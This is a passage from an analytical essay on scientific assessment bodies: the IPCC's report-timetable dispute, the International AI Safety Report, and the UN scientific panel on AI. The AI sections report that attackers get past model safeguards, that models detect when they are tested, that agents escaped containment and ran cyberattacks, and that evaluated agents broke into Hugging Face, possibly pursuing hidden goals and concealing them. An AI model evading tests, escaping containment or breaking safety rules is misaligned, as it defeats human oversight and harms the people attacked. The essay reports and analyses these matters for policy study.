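| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |

The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and officials review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four schedules, only the first report would be out by then. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all the reports by April 2028, but the chair conceded in a paper that delivery before June no longer looked feasible. The governments were therefore arguing about whether ministers would have the other two reports when the stocktake concluded, after the technical work had ended.

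### The case for 2028 and the case for waiting

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. The stocktake is meant to guide the next round of national targets, and without the reports governments would have to rely on the previous assessment, whose evidence mostly dates from before 2022. A climate envoy from a Pacific island told Keating that the delay was a "travesty". Varadhan (2026) writes in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that the questions at stake include how far some warming might be reversible.

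India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. The second schedule in the table has three approval meetings within four months, while the last, based on proposals by Saudi Arabia and India, spreads them over fourteen. A small environment ministry may have the same few officials reading all three drafts and attending the UN climate talks. India told the meeting that it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC exists to do more than inform one process under one treaty. Saudi Arabia objected to a schedule driven by "the political priorities of a select group". Russia thought the risks of waiting, such as losing authors or relying on outdated research, were minimal.

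The workload argument is serious, because the first stocktake showed that governments will quote the reports heavily, and a country that could not review a draft has had no say in what they quote. But the countries with the fewest officials mostly disagree with it. According to Climate Analytics (2025), the majority at Lima, including the least developed countries and small islands, thought the way to include more people was to help them take part. The organisers at Lima also lengthened the periods for government review and reduced the overlaps, but this did not satisfy the opponents. If workload had been their only objection, at least one of them would probably have changed position.

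Saudi Arabia and Russia were also among the four governments that refused to welcome the 2018 report at Katowice, and both have a lot to lose from a stocktake with more on fossil fuels. India and Kenya were not, and their worry about participation looks more genuine, though India also has an interest in how hard the stocktake presses large emerging economies. The clearest way to tell the motives apart would be to offer opponents what they say they lack, such as money for extra reviewers and translated drafts, and see who then accepts the 2028 date.

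### From Addis Ababa to December

In March 2026 the IPCC's leaders left the timetable off the agenda for the Bangkok meeting because the chair, Jim Skea, had detected no flexibility among governments. Saudi Arabia, India, China and others insisted on adding it, and Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the question until October could leave the panel without a budget. At the October session in Addis Ababa, some countries opposed particular budgets because the spending plans implied a particular schedule. Skea suspended the session on 16 October with neither a timetable nor a budget, and called the outcome "a profound disappointment".

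The panel had money but could not spend it without an approved budget, so the secretariat's everyday work and the authors' meetings were at risk from January. Governments resumed talks online on 1 December, although the dispute was about inclusion and more than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Keating that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

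Early on 4 December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea described as a "severe compromise", and put off the decision on the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC said in a press release that work on all the planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief reported that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

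Skea had said that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted to wait have largely got their way without persuading anyone, because failing to agree a timetable delays publication just as a later timetable would. The scientists can keep working towards 2028, but they cannot call the approval meetings themselves.

### The American exit

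The United States has gone further than any other government in the timetable dispute. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept its officials from attending the Hangzhou session. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, including the climate convention and the IPCC.

Leaving the IPCC is simpler than leaving a treaty, since membership is open to any UN member and involves no ratification. In practice, the order means the United States stops sending delegates and money. American scientists can still be authors if an observer organisation nominates them. A later president could send a delegation back at once, whereas returning to the climate convention would require a formal step and could involve the Senate.

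The financial loss is easier to see than the political one. The United States had been among the panel's largest donors, and in March 2026 the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the IPCC was already spending more than it received. The approval meetings will also lose one of their most demanding delegations. That removes a possible objector, but American delegates have often helped find wording that others could accept. An American administration will also find it easier to dismiss a summary that its officials did not approve.

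### Commitment or veto?

Approval binds governments a little, because European judges treat IPCC findings as something governments have agreed to, but it commits them only to a description of the science, not to any action. The United States approved summaries in 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023 but still withdrew from the panel afterwards.

Governments' veto is weak over the central findings, because a delegate who objects has to argue with the people who wrote the chapters supporting them. In 1995 two oil exporters won only a milder adjective. The veto was much stronger over the sensitive parts of the mitigation summary, because a chart can be left out without contradicting the chapters. It is close to absolute over the timetable and the budget. The chapters don't cover when a report should appear, so the authors have no evidence with which to overrule a government that says it needs another year.

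The panel's practices make this veto easy to use. At Bangkok, Germany and France wanted the official minutes to name the countries that spoke for or against a proposal. Saudi Arabia opposed counting speakers, and India argued that under consensus it does not matter how many took each side. Governments could not agree on the minutes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names speakers, so the positions are public, but few ministers will have to defend at home what a specialist bulletin reports. Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that it might be time to declare "that most agree and who blocks".

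The majority could go further and ask for a vote on the timetable in Singapore, on the ground that it is a matter of procedure. It has good reason to hesitate, because the losing governments would still have to approve three summaries line by line and could respond by objecting to individual sentences.

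## The International AI Safety Report and the states that back it

A government can delay approval of an IPCC summary by objecting to a sentence in it. The International AI Safety Report does not need government approval, so its writers decide what it says and publish it even if states disagree. This lets them work quickly, but it also means a government can support the report without accepting anything in it.

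### A chair with the final say

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers were to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit.

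The rules followed three months later, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). A UK government press release said the IPCC's practice had helped inspire them. The IPCC and the AI report both avoid recommendations, but they differ in who controls the text. Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides what the AI report covers, chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the wording.

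Each Bletchley country may nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the UN, the OECD and the European Union have one each. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. Governments have nominated different kinds of people. On the list the UK government updated in July 2025, China's member was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was a Sony executive and France's was the official who coordinates its AI policy. Members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, but governments are not asked to act on them.

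More than 30 people drafted the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the total passes 100 with advisers and panel members. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel, senior academics, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then commented on a fuller version. Unlike the industry engineers on the ozone technology panel, the AI companies comment from outside, so the writers depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

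The report also depends on Britain, which agreed with the other participating countries to keep running the secretariat until they find it a permanent international home (UK government, 2025).

### Recording disagreement and keeping up

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. If panel members disagree over the text, the chair seeks a consensus and, if there is none, decides. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. They may have less influence over the wording than IPCC delegates, who can often get a sentence changed by objecting.

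The International AI Safety Report covers disagreement among researchers in its main text. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of human control were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. This is honest, but a minister can't tell from it whether the experts are evenly split or a handful disagree with the rest. The 2026 edition added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress. These give officials something more definite to plan for, but the range is so wide that it rules out very little.

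The speed of the field is a harder problem. As of late 2025, AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. If progress continues at that rate, agents will be able to complete tasks about three times as long by the time a new edition comes out, so the previous one will be out of date.

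The team therefore published two shorter updates between the first and second editions. The first covered new capabilities and risks. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards, and reported that skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. No update to the 2026 edition seems to have followed by early December 2026, although there were many developments to cover that year.

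### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues released the second edition on 3 February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. They limited it to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all covered in the first edition, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN scientific panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

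The International AI Safety Report found that capabilities were still improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but could fail to count the objects in a picture.

The evidence on biological weapons grew between the first and second editions. The first recorded that one major company had raised its estimate of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". By the second, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. The writers said it was still hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, hold attackers back.

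The International AI Safety Report was more definite about computer security. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in their operations. The report reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On employment, it found no effect on the total number of jobs, but some signs that employers wanted fewer early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

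The International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. It defines this as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. But models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release.

The report's account of cyberattacks became outdated especially quickly, within eight months. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report found in February that AI was not yet carrying out cyberattacks entirely by itself. In a September speech to the UN Security Council, Professor Yoshua Bengio described agents from leading companies that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. These incidents do not meet the report's definition of a loss of control.

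### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The 2026 International AI Safety Report centers on an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its harms takes time to collect. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to those harms.

Rules based on computing power show how an early decision can go wrong. Some governments decide which models need closer attention by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power each time it answers, so a model can now stay under the training threshold and still be more capable than the people who set it expected.

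The evidence is slow to arrive partly because tests before release predict poorly what happens afterwards. In one study cited in the report, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. Their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice, yet the models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. Developers also know things that governments do not, such as what data they trained on and which safety problems they found during development.

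One possible solution is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. This lets it wait for evidence without then spending a year arguing about the response. But it works only if tests can detect the ability, and according to the International AI Safety Report, tests are becoming less reliable.

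Calling the problem a dilemma suggests that acting early and acting late are mistakes of similar size. People who expect irreversible harm would reject that, and so would people who think the danger is mostly speculative. The US Congress settled how much evidence was enough to act on in its 1977 law on the stratosphere, before anyone had found any ozone loss. The International AI Safety Report cannot recommend such a standard, so the choice stays with governments.

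### Three summits and fewer words about the report

Governments made their fullest statements about using the report at the Seoul summit in May 2024, days after the interim version came out. Ministers acknowledged the report and promised to work together on future ones, according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a Philippine account of the meeting. A separate text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), came closer to a commitment. Its signatories intended to use assessments such as this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", which left each government to decide when that was appropriate.

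The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, about two weeks before the Paris summit. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada's office, the summit declaration's passage on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but does not mention the report. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* stresses that their reasons were very different. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

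A signature on a summit declaration is a poor measure of whether a government supports the report. Britain was running the report's secretariat when it refused to sign the Paris declaration. Endorsing the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 did not indicate support for the report either, because the text never mentions it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published that declaration with 92 endorsers. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", but it recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

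| Summit | What the texts say about the report | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers acknowledge it, and a separate statement promises to use such assessments "where appropriate" | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | The passage on trust and safety does not mention it | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Signed | Signed | Signed |

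*The Seoul signatures are those on the ministerial statement.*

All three governments signed only one of these declarations, and that one leaves out the report. India's technology minister had written one of the report's forewords and praised its practical suggestions, including if-then commitments, so the Indian hosts were not hostile to it. Timing may have mattered, because the report came out 16 days before the summit, when diplomats must already have agreed on much of the wording. The ozone panels, by contrast, have to finish months before the parties act on their findings.

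Companies made some safety promises in New Delhi, but these were also voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration sidelined the report, at least as a text for governments to build on.

### The American decision

The United States backed the first edition and still had a panel member, a Commerce Department lawyer, in July 2025. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries, but not the United States. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer when a journalist asked why.

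The Trump administration gave no official reason for declining to back the report. Officials may have disliked the content, or the administration may simply have been leaving international bodies, as it had done with the IPCC a month earlier. Its conduct in New Delhi somewhat weakens the second explanation. Two weeks after declining to back the report, it joined about 90 other governments in endorsing a declaration that contained no demands on American companies and avoided the subject of risk. The administration therefore seems to have been willing to join international statements about AI, but not to back this report. Nobody outside the government can say whether a particular finding led to the decision.

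The decision had no effect on the findings, because Bengio did not need American consent. It did somewhat reduce the report's standing in the United States, the country that matters most, where developers produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. China, whose developers produced 24.2 per cent, kept its seat on the panel.

### The report in national policy

Some governments present the report as their own evidence. The web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which Australia's Department of Industry updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names the Australian panel member. It also concludes that developers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management, a conclusion the report's writers were not allowed to draw. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Britain's technology department, DSIT, described the report as an evidence base for policymakers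 around the world. Inside Privacy expects regulators to use it as a reference point.

These governments have read the report and recommended it to others, but that is much less than changing a policy because of it. The report could not have influenced the deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2023 on the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, because no edition existed yet. Some of the influence runs the other way, since the report describes laws and policies that governments and companies had already adopted.

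### Candour and commitment

Nobody can know what the AI report would have lost in an approval meeting, but the income charts that the IPCC lost in Berlin give some idea. A delegate could have objected that the AI report's chart of the countries where developers produce notable models suggested who should act. The second update also named three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out biological misuse. An American delegate might have asked the writers to remove the names.

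The writers also saved time. They published about two months after the last evidence they used, and governments would probably have spent longer than that on comments and approval. This speed may matter more than the candour in a field where a finding can go out of date in eight months.

The AI report's independence from governments makes it less useful in court. European judges give weight to IPCC reports partly because governments agreed to them. The AI report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a lawyer could not use it in the same way. Bengio's other work may also weaken the report's standing. The rules keep the report neutral, but in September Bengio, its chair, told the Security Council that governments must act now. An opponent can use that statement to question the report, whether or not it affected the text.

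Still, approval might not have made Washington much more committed. The United States approved seven IPCC summaries between 2018 and 2023 and then left the panel. A month later it stopped backing the AI report, whose wording it had no power over. This is only one government under one president, but it dropped its support for both processes despite their very different designs, as one would expect from the bargaining view.

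The ozone panels are a better guide to what the AI report lacks. As with the AI report, the experts approve their own text, but governments have repeatedly acted on the ozone findings because a treaty obliges them to review their controls in light of those findings. The AI summits impose no such obligation. In 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant covered the long-running AI100 study under the headline *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress"). If that is right, the International AI Safety Report can hardly be at fault, since governments were not negotiating any rule it could have informed.

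### What influence would look like

Britain commissioned the report and already wanted governments to take the risks seriously, so its support is poor evidence that the report changed a state's position. A better test would be a government that had something to lose, such as one that is home to a large developer, and that accepted a rule it had opposed. Researchers would need to see the advice that officials gave ministers before and after an edition came out, and check whether officials used the report in reaching the decision or only cited it afterwards.

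Copied wording would help too, as it did with New Zealand's methane target, but the International AI Safety Report recommends no limits or dates. Legislators therefore have little to copy and must look elsewhere for numbers.

Public incidents will make it harder to tell whether the report has influenced states. If governments tighten their rules in 2027, ministers may be reacting to the escaped agents that Bengio described in September, which they would have heard about without any report. Dull findings, such as the growing unreliability of tests before release, are the least likely to reach ministers by another route. If a country that had relied on those tests started to require monitoring after release, and its officials cited that finding as the reason in their advice, that would be good evidence of the report's influence.

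## The UN scientific panel on AI and the first global dialogue

Most governments were not at Bletchley Park and did not help set up the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to serve all 193 member states. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

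### A mandate with few rules

Governments had promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. They created it in 2025 by adopting UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and summarises it in an annual report, which should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. Members can also write shorter "thematic briefs" on pressing subjects, but may not cover military AI. They present the annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners that the same resolution created.

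According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted capacity-building from the resolution, while the European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire computing power, skills and institutions.

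Both could accept the text partly because it left so much out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which did not say how the panel would make its own rules. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have a plenary of governments that decides how experts prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN panel has no plenary, so no government can hold up a report over one sentence, but the panel's members had to work out for themselves what to do when they disagreed.

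### Two votes against

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The list included two Americans and two Chinese. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote.

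The American delegate objected to "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday quotes her as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

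The panel had not yet met, so the United States cannot have been reacting to its findings. The United States had also let the resolution pass six months earlier. The panel cannot regulate anything, but the US government may have feared that its reports would lend authority to rules other governments wanted. The panel was politicized before its first meeting, since a government was already contesting its standing. In the same month, the United States also declined to back the International AI Safety Report.

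Ukraine abstained because of the panel's Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

### What the July report found

The members first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorted its findings into seven domains.

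| Domain | A main finding | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | The length of some software tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months | Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them |
| Science, health, education and farming | An AI system helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease | It worked because patients could get follow-up care |
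| Economy | AI speeds up well-defined writing and coding tasks | Nobody knows whether this will add up to faster growth for whole economies |
| Security and environment | AI models found software flaws that people had missed for decades | Attackers can use the same ability |
| Rights and democracy | In experiments, chatbots' false claims persuaded people as well as true ones | The effect on whole societies is poorly understood |
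| Culture and children | Developers train models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages | More than 1,000 neglected languages have the data and other foundations for inclusion |
| Governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist | Few people measure whether they work |

The panel warned chiefly that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Some of its most useful evidence concerns countries seldom discussed in debates about advanced AI. For example, in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

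The panel handles disagreement best in its discussion of the economy. It reports forecasts ranging from less than 1 per cent of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. It also explains why forecasters differ. In one survey, they disagreed mostly about how the economy would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance.

The panel is less careful with studies of employment. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers a single age group, so the two results may not conflict.

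The panel says almost nothing about its own disagreements. The members declare "a broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point, so a minister can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted the warning about safeguards. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the experts for reaching so much agreement so quickly. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel had smoothed over its differences, although its mandate is to document them. The complaint is fair, given that the ozone technology panel has to record minority views and members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel may note theirs.

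The members also came close to recommending policy. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform was one promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. They suggested that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help" poorer countries. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's own proposal, which overstates what the members wrote. Still, experts on a UN body spoke favorably of the UN's plans, and governments that oppose a UN role in AI will notice.

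### What governments did in Geneva

Five days later, on 6 and 7 July, the first Global Dialogue brought delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres had already told governments "Do not wait" when he introduced the report. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policy, arguing that doing so would politicize the panel's work.

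*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the session and a private discussion about it later that month. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

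Governments took no binding decisions. The main written outcome was a summary by the dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
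- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The first point resembles one of the panel's headings, which says that the divide is about access as well as the capacity to influence AI development. The co-chairs may have taken the phrase from the panel, but the Group of 77 had asked for capacity-building in August 2025, before the panel had any members. None of the four points mentions AI agents, safety testing or the danger of losing control, so the summary reflects the part of the panel's message that most governments already agreed with.

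Some participants in the private discussion were more positive and thought the report had helped the UN extend its attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and could not see what would follow.

### The September brief on the Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that somebody had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that AI agents it was evaluating were responsible. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the incident's implications, on 21 September.

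The brief took a little over two months, a fraction of the time an IPCC special report takes, and because of this speed it came out as an "advance unedited version". A panel can evidently respond to an event within months.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered two explanations for the incident, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief. The simpler explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that companies' training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. If the first explanation is right, companies need better security around their tests, but if the second is right, they may have to change how they train models, which would cost far more. One incident can hardly show which is right, and Bengio's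 argument for the second relied on earlier observations of agents with misaligned goals.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition that requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. People did stop the agents in this case, so under the stricter definition this was not a loss of control. Under the panel's definition, the answer depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". Bengio should probably get the two groups to agree on one definition before a government that dislikes their findings quotes one against the other.

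The brief appeared as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Politicians and companies had already begun responding to the incident. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, lists among the responses questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders.

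### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, but the July report included no individual declarations. It named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) without giving the amounts or terms of their funding. Tucker and colleagues, who raised both points, did not allege that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted it to publish members' interests and set up a committee that could exclude members from particular work. Virginia Dignum, one of the team, supported the idea of a panel and had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

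On 25 September, four days after the brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a stake in the company, and the September brief was not favorable to OpenAI. The tie's importance depends on whether the donor still stood to gain from the company and could influence what a member wrote. It could also affect which subjects the panel prioritizes, which would be harder to detect than a slanted finding. Tucker and colleagues had already asked why the July report gave so much more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and noted that this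 emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by imposing conflict-of-interest rules on their experts. The UN panel's members could adopt equally strict rules themselves, and would be wise to do so before their next report, because a government that wants to ignore the panel now has an easy excuse.

### An IPCC for AI?

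People often describe the panel as an IPCC for AI. Both bodies have a worldwide membership and may not prescribe policy, but the panel, unlike the IPCC, does not need governments to approve its text.

The best argument for a shared evidence base is that most governments have no other independent source. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Even rich governments often lack staff who can assess the most capable models. Without help, officials depend on what companies tell them, and companies design their tests mainly for their largest markets. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money, which safeguards built around fraud in English could easily miss. A government that learns this understands its own interests better, which is the kind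 of influence Haas had in mind.

One objection is that AI changes too fast for annual reports. The panel will present its next report in May 2027, ten months after the first. At the rate of doubling it reported, AI agents will by then be able to complete software tasks about three to six times as long. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent subjects. The September brief shows that this is feasible. Some findings also go out of date slowly. AI has performed poorly in neglected languages for years, and a health ministry that plans around this will not have to start again every few months.

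The objection that companies hold the data is harder to answer. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and the panel acknowledges that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Its account of AI's hacking abilities relies heavily on what Anthropic published about its Mythos model. Ozone scientists could independently check what governments reported by measuring CFC-11 in the air, but nothing comparable exists for a model that a company keeps on its own computers. The Hugging Face case suggests a partial substitute. The victim reported the break-in before OpenAI confirmed the cause, so outsiders can sometimes detect what AI agents do even when they can't inspect them. If governments required victims and developers to report such incidents, the panel would have some evidence that developers had not selected.

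Critics also point out that there is no treaty for the findings to feed into. The climate precedent is somewhat encouraging, because the General Assembly opened talks on a convention within months of the IPCC's first report, but it has not done the same for general-purpose AI. Single governments can act without any panel. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, then let them return 18 days later. A panel's findings can still inform national laws, but the companies that build the most capable models are based in only a few countries, and warning other governments does little to change how those companies behave.

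### May 2027 and the Manchester Compact

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far authorised only this further session. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so the panel could outlast the dialogue it was set up to inform.

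Other governments are building their own forums. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The first three topics match gaps that the panel described in July, but Britain has promoted AI safety since the Bletchley summit, so the overlap does not show that the panel influenced the proposal.

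The consultations before Geneva recorded what governments wanted before the panel's first report, so they provide a baseline for testing its influence. If the organisers ask the same questions before New York, researchers can see whether governments still put capacity-building first. A shift towards safety would not by itself show the panel's influence, since the Hugging Face breach may have worried governments anyway. The panel would deserve some credit if the shift were largest in countries that have no experts of their own to test AI models and whose officials had worked with the panel.

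Rules about neglected languages would be a clearer test of the panel's influence, because the subject rarely makes headlines. For example, a health ministry might stop hospitals from using machine translation until somebody has tested it in the local language, and cite the panel's evidence in its internal advice.

The United States, which voted against the panel, is the hardest government to persuade. If American negotiators accepted a duty to report AI incidents under the Manchester Compact, their instructions would show why. Instructions that relied on the September brief would be strong evidence that the panel had influenced the decision. If they relied on American agencies' own investigation of the breach, the incident would have persuaded the United States without the panel's help.
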